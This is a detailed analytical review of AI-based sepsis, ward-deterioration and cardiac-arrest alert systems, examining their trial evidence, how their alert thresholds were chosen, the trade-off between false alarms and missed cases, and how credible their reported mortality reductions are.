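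If the adjusted ratios are right, for every 10,000 patients screened, the alerts prevented about 49 deaths and led to 14 more *C. difficile* infections, 15 more emergency calls and 69 more patients starting kidney support. Even if one in ten of those infections were fatal (an invented figure), they would offset only one or two of the 49 deaths prevented. So the infections matter to the decision mainly if the mortality benefit is much smaller than reported.

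The kidney and emergency-call results are harder to explain. Patients who survive longer have more time to need dialysis, but one would expect an alert that prevents deaths to reduce cardiac arrests too. COVID-19 can cause both kidney failure and cardiac arrest, so the adjustment may not have fully removed the pandemic's effect.

The trial gives little sign that total antibiotic use rose. Patients averaged 83.8 antibiotic-free days out of 90 with visible alerts and 83.9 with hidden ones. After adjustment, patients with visible alerts had about a third of an antibiotic-free day more. However, the researchers counted patients who died as having zero antibiotic-free days, so 49 fewer deaths per 10,000 would by themselves produce a gain of about that size.

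SCREEN compared a two-point alert threshold with no alerts. Researchers would have to randomise wards to different thresholds to learn whether one point or three would work better.

### Faster antibiotics in a Thai emergency department

The Thai trial tested a machine-learning alert in one emergency department and randomised clusters of patients. According to Taj and colleagues, 68.4% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% under usual care. Within three hours, the figures were 94.5% and 89.0%. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), who also review the trial in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, say the hour was counted from triage.

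This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but the likely effect on deaths is small. If timely antibiotics save one patient in 48, as in the Michigan estimate, giving them to an extra 5.5% of patients within three hours would prevent about one death for every 870 patients with sepsis. No single emergency department could detect such a small effect. Usual care was already fast, so the alert could improve it only slightly. A department where half of septic patients wait longer than three hours could gain more from the same software at the same threshold.

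### How COMPOSER withholds uncertain scores

COMPOSER, a neural network developed at the University of California San Diego, predicts every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. Before producing a score, it checks whether the patient's data resemble its training data. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe the check in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*.

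The network first condenses the patient's measurements into a short list of numbers. It compares this list with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. For each set, it calculates

p = stored examples at least as unusual as the new patient / all stored examples

If p is 5% or less for both sets, the patient resembles neither group. The system labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score, so no alert goes out. This can happen because of a data-entry error, many missing laboratory results or a kind of patient who is rare in the model's data. The general method is called conformal prediction.

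In more than 6 million hourly checks, the system labelled about 20% of checks on patients without sepsis as indeterminate, compared with 8% of checks on patients with sepsis. Across the six patient groups studied, a median of 1.1% of patients with sepsis had every check in the relevant period labelled indeterminate.

Withholding a score also trades missed cases against false alarms, because an indeterminate result looks the same to a nurse as a low score. The researchers allowed for this by selecting the stored examples using the F2 score, whose formula weights a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm. They also suggest that an indeterminate result could prompt staff to order the missing laboratory tests.

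Shashikumar and colleagues report that COMPOSER produced 78% to 86% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network at a second hospital system. This is hard to reconcile with the PPVs they report for the emergency department there, which were 13.4% for COMPOSER and 13.0% for the simpler network. At similar sensitivity, removing 78% of the false alarms should have raised a PPV of 13% to about 40%. The simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's other features, such as giving less weight to old measurements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of withholding scores.

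### What nurses did with the alerts

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments. They set the threshold for 80% sensitivity, the same target as TREWS at Johns Hopkins. That threshold gave a PPV of 20% in earlier data. Physicians reviewed the model's output during a silent trial, and the team adjusted the system before it went live in December 2022.

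The alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart. The nurse could answer that no infection was suspected, that treatment or tests were already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Any answer silenced the alert for 8 or 12 hours. Nurses chose to notify a doctor for about 55% of alerts and closed 5.9% without answering. These proportions stayed steady for five months, but the average nurse received 1.65 alerts a month, so the study offers little evidence of how staff would respond to a lower threshold.

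The system sent 235 alerts a month, or about 1,100 over the study, during which 1,152 patients had sepsis. This is surprisingly few, because 80% sensitivity and a PPV of 20% would produce about 4,600. The system did not alert if staff had already started the standard set of sepsis treatments or if no nurse opened the chart, which may explain much of the gap. If the PPV was still 20%, only about 220 alerts were for patients with sepsis, which would cover fewer than one in five of those patients. The 80% target therefore describes the model's scores, and the alerts that nurses saw may have reached a much smaller share of cases.

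### Fewer deaths than forecast in San Diego

After COMPOSER went live, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with 10.3% before. Boussina and colleagues used trends, season and patient characteristics to forecast what mortality would have been without the alerts, and got 11.4%, with a confidence interval from 9.8% to 13.0%. They therefore estimate that COMPOSER reduced mortality by 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives saved in five months.

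More than half of that reduction comes from the forecast that mortality would have risen without the alerts; observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points. The forecast may be right, since the alerts went live in winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse. But both departments started using the alerts at the same time, so neither could serve as a comparison to check the forecast. Mortality fell significantly at the hospital that serves many poorer patients but did not change significantly at the other.

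The treatment data do not easily explain 22 lives saved. Of the patients, 84.6% received antibiotics on time, compared with a forecast of 82.8%. At the Michigan rate, that improvement would have saved less than one life. More patients also received the recommended fluids (59.3% compared with 53.9%), and the alerts may have made staff more attentive to sepsis generally. But if only 220 alerts were for patients with sepsis, saving 22 lives would mean saving one life for every ten true alerts.

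Another possible explanation is that the group of patients counted as septic changed. Arabi and colleagues raise this concern about before-and-after studies in general. Suppose 14 of 100 patients with sepsis die. An alert then leads doctors to test and treat 20 more people with milder illness, who now count as sepsis cases and all survive. Mortality falls from 14% to 11.7%, although the alert has not saved anyone.

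In San Diego, the number of sepsis cases rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day after the alerts began. If the additional cases were all mild, they could account for the whole fall from 10.3% to 9.5%. But median organ-failure scores and lactate levels were the same before and after, which is evidence against this explanation. Winter infections could also have caused the increase in cases.

The study gives hospitals a reason to test COMPOSER further, but its estimate of lives saved is too uncertain to use as the benefit in a threshold calculation. UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026) discloses that three of its researchers, Aaron Boussina, Shamim Nemati and Atul Malhotra, cofounded and hold equity in Clairyon, a digital-health start-up.

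### A second check near the threshold

The San Diego team has since added a large language model that reads doctors' and nurses' notes (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*). The system alerts whenever COMPOSER's score is at least 0.75 and never alerts below 0.5. Between those scores, the language model searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. For these scores, the system alerts only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

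This is Pauker and Kassirer's two-threshold scheme, with a test that takes no staff time. In 754 emergency visits in 2024, it raised PPV from 25% to 58% while sensitivity stayed at 71%. False alerts fell from three for each true alert to fewer than one. Sepsis was unusually common in this sample, at 18%, so PPV should be lower in a typical emergency department. The study measured accuracy and did not test whether patients did better.

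In June 2026, UC San Diego Health announced a newer project that uses language models to check whether doctors followed the US quality standard for sepsis and to send them feedback, often while the patient is still in hospital. Compliance reportedly improved. The project evaluates feedback on treatment rather than an alert, so it doesn't help determine an alert's value.

### Pooled studies and English hospitals

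*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies. Alert systems were associated with 19% lower mortality, and electronic ones with 22%. Only one of the studies, the MetroHealth study, was a randomised trial. Most of the others were observational, and a change in who counts as septic could bias many of their results in the same direction, which pooling would not correct.

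An earlier meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, found that mortality was 44% lower with machine learning alerts and 27% lower with fixed-rule alerts. The confidence intervals overlap, and the two kinds of alert were tested in different studies with different patients, so the difference is weak evidence that replacing a rule with a model would save more lives.

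In *Digital innovation in healthcare*, an evaluation in England's National Health Service (NHS), Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025) dealt more directly with the problem of changing diagnoses. They followed everyone admitted with a bacterial infection that could lead to sepsis, whether or not a doctor diagnosed sepsis. They compared four NHS trusts, which each run several hospitals, and adjusted for existing trends and for differences between patients.

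| Trust | What it introduced | Odds of death afterwards (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paper screening tool | 0.93 (0.82 to 1.05) |
| B | Digital alert, locally adapted | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.05) |
| C | Digital alert supplied with the record system | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.91) |
| D | New electronic record system, no sepsis tool | 1.27 (1.01 to 1.61) |

Mortality fell clearly at one of the two trusts with digital alerts. At trust D, the odds of death rose by 27% after a change that involved no sepsis alert. Other events at a hospital can therefore shift mortality by at least as much as the fall at trust C, which makes the other trusts' results harder to interpret.

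ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a summary from a health-research partnership, reports more favourable results for the alert in its region. Among patients whom the alert flagged, mortality was 14% lower in relative terms, and patients were 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour. The summary presents both as benefits, but some alerts are false, and faster antibiotics harm patients who have no bacterial infection.

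### Counting unnecessary antibiotics

Few of these studies measured what happened to patients without sepsis. Boussina and colleagues list this omission as a limitation of their study. Kim and colleagues pooled results on deaths, intensive-care admissions, length of stay and how promptly septic patients received treatment, and they call for research on false positives and the antibiotics that follow them. A hospital that relied on this literature would have many estimates of an alert's benefit and almost none of its harm, so it would tend to set its threshold too low.

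A patient can also need antibiotics without having sepsis. In the San Diego study of the language model, two clinicians reviewed 50 false alerts and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Antibiotics might well have been right for those 31, although their doctors may have suspected the infection without the alert. The other 19 alerts could have prompted doctors to give antibiotics that would probably not have helped. Treating all 50 alerts as equally harmful would overstate how much harm false alerts do.

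*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a preprint from May 2026, is an attempt to measure overtreatment directly. It evaluates Epic's Early Detection of Sepsis Model, which it abbreviates as ESM, though other papers use that abbreviation for the Epic Sepsis Model. The abstract does not specify the model's version, and the name alone is not enough to identify it, because many hospitals were still running the first version during the study.

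The study covers 101,138 hospital encounters in one health system, 14,254 of them in the four months after clinicians could see the scores. The researchers trained models on the earlier period to predict what would have happened without ESM:

| | Expected without ESM | Observed with ESM |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Received antibiotics | 47.0% | 43.5% |
| "False positive harm" | 41.7% | 37.7% |

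If these results are right, the alert reduced both deaths and overtreatment. A low score could in principle reduce overtreatment by reassuring a doctor who would otherwise have prescribed antibiotics as a precaution.

But the alert alone could not credibly have reduced mortality this much. The result implies about 87 fewer deaths in four months. If 7% of patients had sepsis, as in the Michigan validation of the first Epic model, there were about 1,000 septic patients, and the alert would have had to save one in every 11 or 12 of them. A change in the mix of patients more likely explains much of the fall, and could also have reduced antibiotic use. Sepsis was also less common after the scores became visible.

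The figure for false positive harm needs the same caution. It is 37.7%, close to the share of all patients who received antibiotics, so it seems to count mainly people who had antibiotics without having sepsis. Many hospital patients receive antibiotics for good reasons, such as preventing infection during surgery or treating pneumonia that has not caused organ failure. To get a figure for its threshold calculation, a hospital could show staff the alert on some wards and run it silently on others, as the Saudi hospitals did. It could then compare how many flagged patients without a bacterial infection started antibiotics in each group, and how many of them came to harm.

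## Ward alerts for deterioration and cardiac arrest: thresholds set by staff capacity

Patients on ordinary hospital wards can deteriorate for many reasons besides sepsis, such as bleeding or heart failure. Nurses usually measure vital signs only three or four times a day, so hours can pass before anyone notices. Many hospitals have a rapid response team, a small group with intensive-care training that comes to the ward when a patient gets worse. A ward alert is supposed to bring that team sooner.

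A false ward alert usually leads to a check of the patient rather than a course of antibiotics, so it mainly takes up staff time. Hospitals have therefore tended to set these thresholds according to how many alerts their staff can handle.

Few systems try to predict cardiac arrest alone, because it is rare. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system*, counted 50 arrests in 55,083 admissions to the wards of four South Korean hospitals. At that rate, a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would produce about 139 false alerts for each arrest it predicted. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were seven times as common as arrests. Counting either event as a true case would reduce the ratio to about 17 false alerts for each true one, at the same sensitivity and specificity.

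### One alert a day for every 35 patients

Kaiser Permanente runs 21 hospitals in Northern California. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor calculates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. The model is a logistic regression built from 649,418 Kaiser hospitalisations. It uses laboratory results, vital signs, existing illnesses and time in hospital, among other data.

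The system described in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) alerts when a patient's risk of deterioration reaches 8%. This threshold produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49% of deteriorations. Before a pilot at two hospitals, clinicians agreed to this threshold and found the resulting workload of 10 to 12 evaluations per true case acceptable.

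If 8% is treated as a threshold probability, it implies that a missed case is as bad as 11.5 false alerts. That ratio is plausible, but the staff agreed to a workload, and nobody seems to have derived the threshold from the harms of missed cases and false alerts.

With a fixed number of alerts, a better model finds more cases for the same work. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives points for abnormal vital signs, and nurses can add it up by hand. At one alert a day per 35 patients, NEWS would have caught 40% of deteriorations. Kaiser's model finds about nine more of every 100 deteriorating patients with the same number of alerts.

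A fixed risk threshold produces a steady number of alerts only while the mix of patients stays the same. If a winter epidemic fills the wards with sicker people, more patients will pass the 8% threshold and the number of alerts will rise. To keep the number constant, the hospital would have to raise the threshold, perhaps to 12%, and a patient with a 10% risk would no longer trigger an alert. It would be accepting more risk because its staff were busy, even though missing a case did as much harm as before. That may be unavoidable for a few weeks, but managers should know they are doing it.

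### Why remote nurses see the alert first

At Kaiser, alerts go to a specially trained nurse at another site, and ward staff do not see the scores. The remote nurse reads the patient's record and, if necessary, contacts the rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the patient's doctor. The doctor can arrange a transfer to intensive care, an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse then keeps checking that staff follow the agreed steps.

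Kaiser chose this arrangement to protect ward staff from alarm fatigue. In the pilot, clinicians had seen the scores on a dashboard that updated every six hours. The extra step is practical because reading a chart takes only a few minutes of the 12-hour warning.

The remote nurse can also recognise some false alerts before they interrupt anyone, such as when a reading was obviously wrong or the doctor has already started treatment. But the nurse can't see the patient, and might dismiss a true alert because it looks harmless on the chart. Escobar and colleagues do not separate the effect of this screening from that of the rest of the programme, so it is unclear how many useful alerts it stops.

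Remote screening is much cheaper when a large group of hospitals shares it. During the study, 43,949 hospitalisations at 19 hospitals reached the threshold, which is fewer than two a day at each hospital but about 34 a day across all of them. A hospital screening alone would need a nurse available day and night for fewer than two alerts a day. The rapid response nurses were also on duty around the clock with no patients of their own, and Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals may be unable to copy this arrangement.

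A reliable response can make up for a high threshold. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians promptly agreed with only about half of the true TREWS alerts. If staff responded properly to every Kaiser alert, a sensitivity of 49% would help about as many patients as a sensitivity of 93% with a proper response to half the alerts.

### Did the Kaiser alerts reduce deaths?

Kaiser introduced the programme at the 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared patients who reached the alert threshold after the programme began at their hospital with earlier patients who would have triggered an alert. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients died after the programme began, compared with 20.4% before. After adjusting for severity of illness, existing trends and other factors, they found that the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (confidence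 interval 10% to 22%). They estimate an absolute difference of 3.8 percentage points, or one death avoided for every 26 patients with an alert.

Kaiser drew lots to set the starting order of only the three hospitals with the most expected deaths and transfers, and chose the order of the other 16 for practical reasons. The timing of the fall in deaths also raises a question. The figures below combine Escobar and colleagues' results for each hospital, without adjustment.

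| When the hospital started | Hospitals | Mortality before | Mortality after |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to May 2017 | 3 | 22% | 17% |
| September 2017 to September 2018 | 10 | 21% | 16% |
| November 2018 to January 2019 | 6 | 20% | 11% |

Mortality fell most at hospitals that had used the programme for less than four months when the study ended, even though staff should get better at using the alerts with practice. Mortality may have been falling at all the hospitals anyway, which would exaggerate the programme's apparent benefit most at the late starters. The analysis also counted patients as alive if their follow-up ended early. Probably only about 1,000 of the 15,487 hospitalisations with an active alert came in the last month, too few for this to explain a 16% reduction, but they made up a larger share of hospitalisations at the late starters.

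The researchers adjusted for trends over time, and patients who never reached the alert threshold provide another check. If care had been improving generally, these patients should have benefited too, but their adjusted risk of death was only 3% lower after the programme began, a difference that chance could explain. This supports the view that the programme itself helped, although a general improvement might have helped the sickest patients most. It also suggests that attending to patients with alerts did not harm the others.

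It is still unclear how the programme would have saved lives. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs or in the treatments they gave. Patients were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but this change would not lower mortality. The researchers cannot rule out a broad change in hospital culture. Kaiser Permanente (2020) attributes the results to close collaboration between staff as well as to the software.

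Earlier systems had less success. Escobar and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues in which alerts shortened hospital stays but changed neither mortality nor intensive-care admissions. Bedoya and colleagues found that an automated version of NEWS had no effect on either outcome and that frontline nurses largely ignored it. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of published reviews, finds only limited and inconsistent evidence that early warning scores improve outcomes. Kaiser's result is therefore among the more favourable, and it came from a programme with far more staff handling each alert than most.

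If the reduction in deaths is roughly correct, a threshold of 8% is probably too high when judged by the harms alone. Patients just below the threshold must benefit less from an alert than the average patient who gets one now, but even if they benefited only a tenth as much, every 260 extra alerts would prevent one death. Few people would consider 260 chart reviews and bedside visits too many for that. The reason to stay at 8% would then be a shortage of nurses.

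### DeepCARS and the existing early warning scores

DeepCARS, from the South Korean company VUNO, is a neural network that estimates the chance of cardiac arrest within 24 hours on a scale from 0 to 100. Its only inputs are blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, the patient's age and the time of each measurement. Because it doesn't require laboratory results, it can update the score whenever a nurse records new vital signs.

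Cho and colleagues ran it for three months at four teaching hospitals, alongside NEWS, the similar Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and a set of alarms for single abnormal readings. The rapid response team saw the alarms from all four systems and decided which patients needed help.

The researchers used a threshold of 95 for DeepCARS because they considered it equivalent to 5 points on MEWS and NEWS, the most common trigger for those scores. This makes the comparison fair, but it also carries over the older scores' balance between missed cases and false alarms, even if 5 points was too high or too low for these hospitals.

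DeepCARS ranked patients better than NEWS or MEWS did, with an AUROC of 0.87 for arrest or unplanned transfer, compared with 0.77 for NEWS and 0.76 for MEWS. At the same sensitivity, it produced 47% fewer alarms than MEWS and 69% fewer than NEWS. Cho and colleagues also counted an alarm as appropriate if the team then acted, for example by giving fluids, moving the patient to intensive care or recommending a do-not-resuscitate order. The first and last columns of the table below are calculated from their percentages.

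| System | Alarms for every 100 from DeepCARS | Share the team acted on | Alarms the team acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCARS | 100 | 21.6% | 22 |
| MEWS | 187 | 15.8% | 30 |
| NEWS | 320 | 10.3% | 33 |
| Single abnormal readings | 541 | 1.7% | 9 |

A larger share of DeepCARS alarms led to action, but the older scores led to more actions in total. Switching from MEWS to DeepCARS would remove about ten alarms that needed no action for each one the team would have acted on. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the lost actions were. Many may have been minor, since about two thirds of the interventions in the study were "borderline", such as fluids, oxygen or further tests. Some may also have been responses to repeated alarms for patients DeepCARS had already flagged.

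The last column is only a rough guide. It is odd that the single-reading alarms led to so few actions if they were as sensitive as the others. The team also knew which system had raised each alarm, so doctors who trusted DeepCARS may have been more likely to act on its alarms.

DeepCARS gave earlier warning than MEWS and NEWS when the researchers compared the systems at equal specificity. Fifteen hours before an arrest or transfer, it had flagged 39% of the affected patients, compared with 25% for MEWS and 27% for NEWS.

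A hospital can't convert a cost ratio directly into a DeepCARS threshold, because the score is not a usable probability. Cho and colleagues report an average error of 0.18 between predicted and observed risk, when fewer than 1% of admissions involved an arrest or transfer, though they call DeepCARS well calibrated compared with the older scores. At a threshold of 95, the team found something to do for about one alarm in five.

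### Matching the number of alerts a hospital already has

In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether DeepCARS prevents cardiac arrests, which the 2023 study had not done. Their controlled trial was not randomised, so other differences between the groups could have affected the result. Some of the trial's authors work for VUNO, as did the 2023 study's first author.

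A stronger test is the randomised trial VITAL-MD, in which hospitals will replace their usual early warning scores with DeepCARS in stages. According to its protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, each hospital has its own threshold, chosen from past records so that DeepCARS produces about as many alerts as the hospital's existing system.

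This reverses the approach of the 2023 study, which held sensitivity constant and measured how many fewer alarms resulted. In VITAL-MD, the rapid response teams will have about as much work as before, and any benefit should come from their visiting patients who need them more. If deaths or arrests fall in the trial, other hospitals might see the same improvement without hiring more staff.

The method assumes that the current number of alerts is about right. A team that already ignores half of its alerts would receive just as many from DeepCARS. The more accurate alerts might restore some trust, but they wouldn't give a busy team more time to respond. A hospital whose old system rarely alerted would keep a high threshold, even if its team had time to respond to more alerts.

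The trial also suppresses repeated alerts for the same patient within a calendar day, so the length of the suppression depends on the time of the first alert. A patient who triggers an alert at 1:00 a.m. can't trigger another for 23 hours, while one who triggers an alert at 11:00 p.m. can trigger another after an hour. Suppressing alerts for a fixed period, such as 12 hours after each one, would treat both patients alike.

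VUNO has also developed a version for intensive care, which *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* evaluates. The paper notes that algorithms have performed worse in clinical use than in computer tests, and that hospitals have had to suppress alerts or change thresholds before staff would tolerate the alerts. Teams should therefore treat a threshold chosen from past records as a starting point and revise it after working with the alerts for a few weeks.

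### Calling the rapid response team automatically

RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey health system, took the decision to call the rapid response team away from ward staff. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that comes with Epic's record system and is based on vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and notifies the team when a patient reaches the highest band, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*.

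A committee began testing the index at the system's main hospital in February 2023. It checked how often alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients, found them too sensitive and adjusted them. It then defined three bands: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59 and red from 60. As Becker's Hospital Review reports, the committee also decided to alert the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor.

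| | Kaiser Permanente | DeepCARS in the 2023 study | RWJBarnabas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | 8% risk within 12 hours | 95 out of 100 | 60 out of 100 |
| Basis for the threshold | A workload that staff accepted | Equivalence to existing scores | Frequency of alerts and a check of which patients had them |
| Who receives the alert | Remote nurse | Rapid response team | Rapid response team |
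| What happens next | Nurse reads the chart and decides whether to contact the team | Team reviews the alarm and decides whether to act | The alert itself activates the team |

Nahass and colleagues (2026) evaluated the programme in 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals whose score passed 60. Hospital mortality in this group fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% afterwards, and the adjusted odds of death were 18% lower (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

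The raw percentages show a 24% fall in the odds of death, but this overstates the improvement because part of it is due to differences between the earlier and later patients. Applying the adjusted figure to the original mortality of 23.1% gives about 19.8%, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so mortality might have fallen for other reasons. As with the sepsis alerts in San Diego, the group of patients counted may also have changed. Nurses who know that the score matters may record vital signs more often, including brief abnormal readings that nobody would have written down before. One such reading can push a fairly stable patient over the threshold. Adjusting for severity only partly corrects for this, because it relies on the same records.

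Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* attributes the benefit to a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications. The researchers credit "the partnership around the algorithm" in a statement published by RWJBarnabas Health. They are probably right, but if so, another hospital cannot use the study to estimate how much it would gain from the automatic notifications alone.

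### What is gained and lost without a clinician's decision

The automatic call keeps a true alert from failing because a busy nurse doesn't open it, a junior nurse hesitates to summon senior colleagues for a patient who looks well, or a doctor wrongly dismisses it, as sometimes happened at Johns Hopkins. Thomas Nahass, an intensive-care physician who led the study, says in Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* that the aim was to reach patients before intervention becomes much harder.

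The drawback is that nobody who knows the patient can stop a call before it goes out. A bedside nurse may know that the patient's blood pressure is always low, that the abnormal pulse was taken just after a walk, or that the patient has asked not to go to intensive care. Kaiser's remote nurses can find some of this in the chart. At RWJBarnabas, the team finds out after the alert has interrupted its work, and time spent on a false call may delay its visit to another patient.

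Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports that the team's activations rose as deaths fell. A hospital choosing a threshold needs to know how much activations rose. If every patient with a score above 60 led to one automatic call, the adjusted result would mean about 30 calls for each death avoided. Some of those patients would have had a visit anyway, which would lower the number of extra calls per death avoided, though patients who crossed the threshold repeatedly would raise it.

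An automatic call therefore needs either a more accurate score or a higher threshold than an alert that a nurse screens first. NEWS, which requires no machine learning, outperformed the Epic index in a comparison covering 362,926 hospital encounters. RWJBarnabas might have had the same benefit with fewer false calls if it had used a better score to trigger the same response.

The hospital also has to make sure that nurses keep calling the team themselves. If they call less often because they expect the software to do it, patients who are deteriorating with a score below 60 would be worse off than before the programme began. A fall in nurses' calls, which a hospital can easily count, would be an early sign of this.

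### The benefit for a patient just above the threshold

Both Kaiser and RWJBarnabas measured the average effect on everyone above the threshold, but a decision to move the threshold depends on the patients close to it, who may benefit much less.

Regression discontinuity can measure whether an alert changes outcomes. Patients who score just below a threshold are nearly as ill as those who score just above it, but only the second group triggers alerts. If outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, the alert is the likely reason. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this method on 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where an alert based on the Epic index prompted nurses and doctors to review the patient together. The alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who had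 a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

An effect this large at the threshold would be a reason to lower it, because patients slightly below would probably benefit too. But the outcome combines three very different events. A nurse and a doctor who have already met at the bedside have less need to call the rapid response team, so calls can fall even if the patient does no better. The RWJBarnabas programme could look harmful by the same outcome, because it is designed to make more calls. A study meant to guide a threshold should report deaths and arrests separately from calls.

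Kaiser could apply the method to its own records by comparing patients whose risk peaked just below 8% with those whose risk peaked just above it. This would test the threshold better than comparing hospitals before and after the alerts began, and it would not require a new trial.

### Two-stage alerting and the Danish comparison

All three ward programmes rely on people to sort the alerts at some point. Another option is to use a simple score for every patient, then a more complex one for those the first score picks out. A study of 15 Danish hospitals, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, suggests where the complex score would be most useful.

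The preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits* compared three ways of predicting death within 24 hours: NEWS, a simplified version without blood pressure or temperature called NEWS-Light, and a gradient-boosted model that also used laboratory results and medical history. It weighted patients differently to correct for treatment, since a patient whom doctors save would otherwise look like a false alarm. The gradient-boosted model had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for NEWS and 0.88 for NEWS-Light.

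The published analysis covers 2,080,765 hospital encounters. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports its results as differences in net benefit, measured in additional correct identifications per 10,000 patients.

| Patients | Most the complex model added to NEWS | Loss from using NEWS-Light instead of NEWS |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9 | 1.7 (preprint) |
| Low risk (NEWS 0 to 4) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
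| High risk (NEWS 7 or more) | 78.1 | 60.2 |

The gain per patient was about 40 times as large in the high-risk group as in the whole population, partly because a larger share of high-risk patients die. Net benefit cannot exceed the share of patients who have the event, so even a perfect model could add very little per 10,000 patients in a group where hardly anyone dies within a day. The figures do not establish that the complex model is better at ranking high-risk patients than low-risk ones.

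They do support two-stage alerting. If 200 of 10,000 patients had a NEWS of 7 or more (an invented share), using the complex model for those 200 would add about 1.6 correct identifications, compared with 1.9 from using it for all 10,000. The hospital would get most of the benefit while limiting its new alerts to one patient in 50.

Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for patients who are already unstable, partly because of computing costs. But once a model is connected to the record system, running it for another patient costs very little compared with a nurse's time. It would make more sense to calculate the complex score for everyone and set a stricter alert threshold.

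Low-risk patients also contribute more to the total gain than their rate of 0.9 per 10,000 suggests. If 9,000 of the 10,000 patients had a NEWS of 4 or less, that rate would give about 0.8 identifications, half as many as in the high-risk group. (The gains do not add up exactly to 1.9 because each is the maximum over a range of thresholds.) Staff are also less likely to be worried about these patients already, so they would more often learn something new from a correct alert. A hospital could keep a very high second threshold for low-risk patients, so that the model raises an alert only when it gives a very high probability that NEWS has missed something.

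Staff usually know about high-risk patients already. A NEWS of 7 normally calls for an urgent assessment, so a second alert with the same warning would add little. The complex score would be more useful for deciding which patients the team should see first, or which can safely wait, especially when the team cannot visit everyone.

Two stages can also increase the number of missed cases. If the first score picks out 80% of the patients who will deteriorate and the second flags 90% of those, the final sensitivity is 72%. The first threshold should therefore be low, because running the second calculation on too many patients adds little work, but patients excluded by the first score are never assessed by the second.

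The preprint also recommends considering NEWS-Light to save nursing time, estimating that it would free about three minutes per patient encounter and 98 full-time posts a year. The results suggest that the simplified score would be safe only for low-risk patients, since it performed much worse in the high-risk group. But the researchers defined those groups using the full NEWS, which a nurse cannot calculate without measuring the patient's blood pressure. A ward could take a full set of measurements on admission, switch to the shorter set for patients who score low, and return to the full set as soon as a reading changes or a nurse is worried.

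## Cardiac arrest detection in Copenhagen emergency calls

People who phone the emergency number about a cardiac arrest often don't know that it is one. The dispatcher has to recognize the arrest from what they report, then talk them through chest compressions until an ambulance arrives. *Race against time*, a Swedish doctoral thesis (Byrsell, 2024), gives the American Heart Association's goals as recognition within 60 seconds and first compressions within 90. A dispatcher has to judge an alert during the call, whereas a remote nurse at Kaiser could spend a few minutes reading a chart.

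Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training. Fewer than 1% of their calls concern a cardiac arrest, so each of the roughly 65 dispatchers handles only 10 to 20 arrests a year. According to Region Hovedstaden, the capital region's authority, there are about 1,300 arrests a year, and neither the caller nor the dispatcher recognises about 230 of them.

The emergency service and a Danish start-up, Corti, built software to reduce that number. The software converts the call to text and recalculates the probability of cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. If the probability passes a threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

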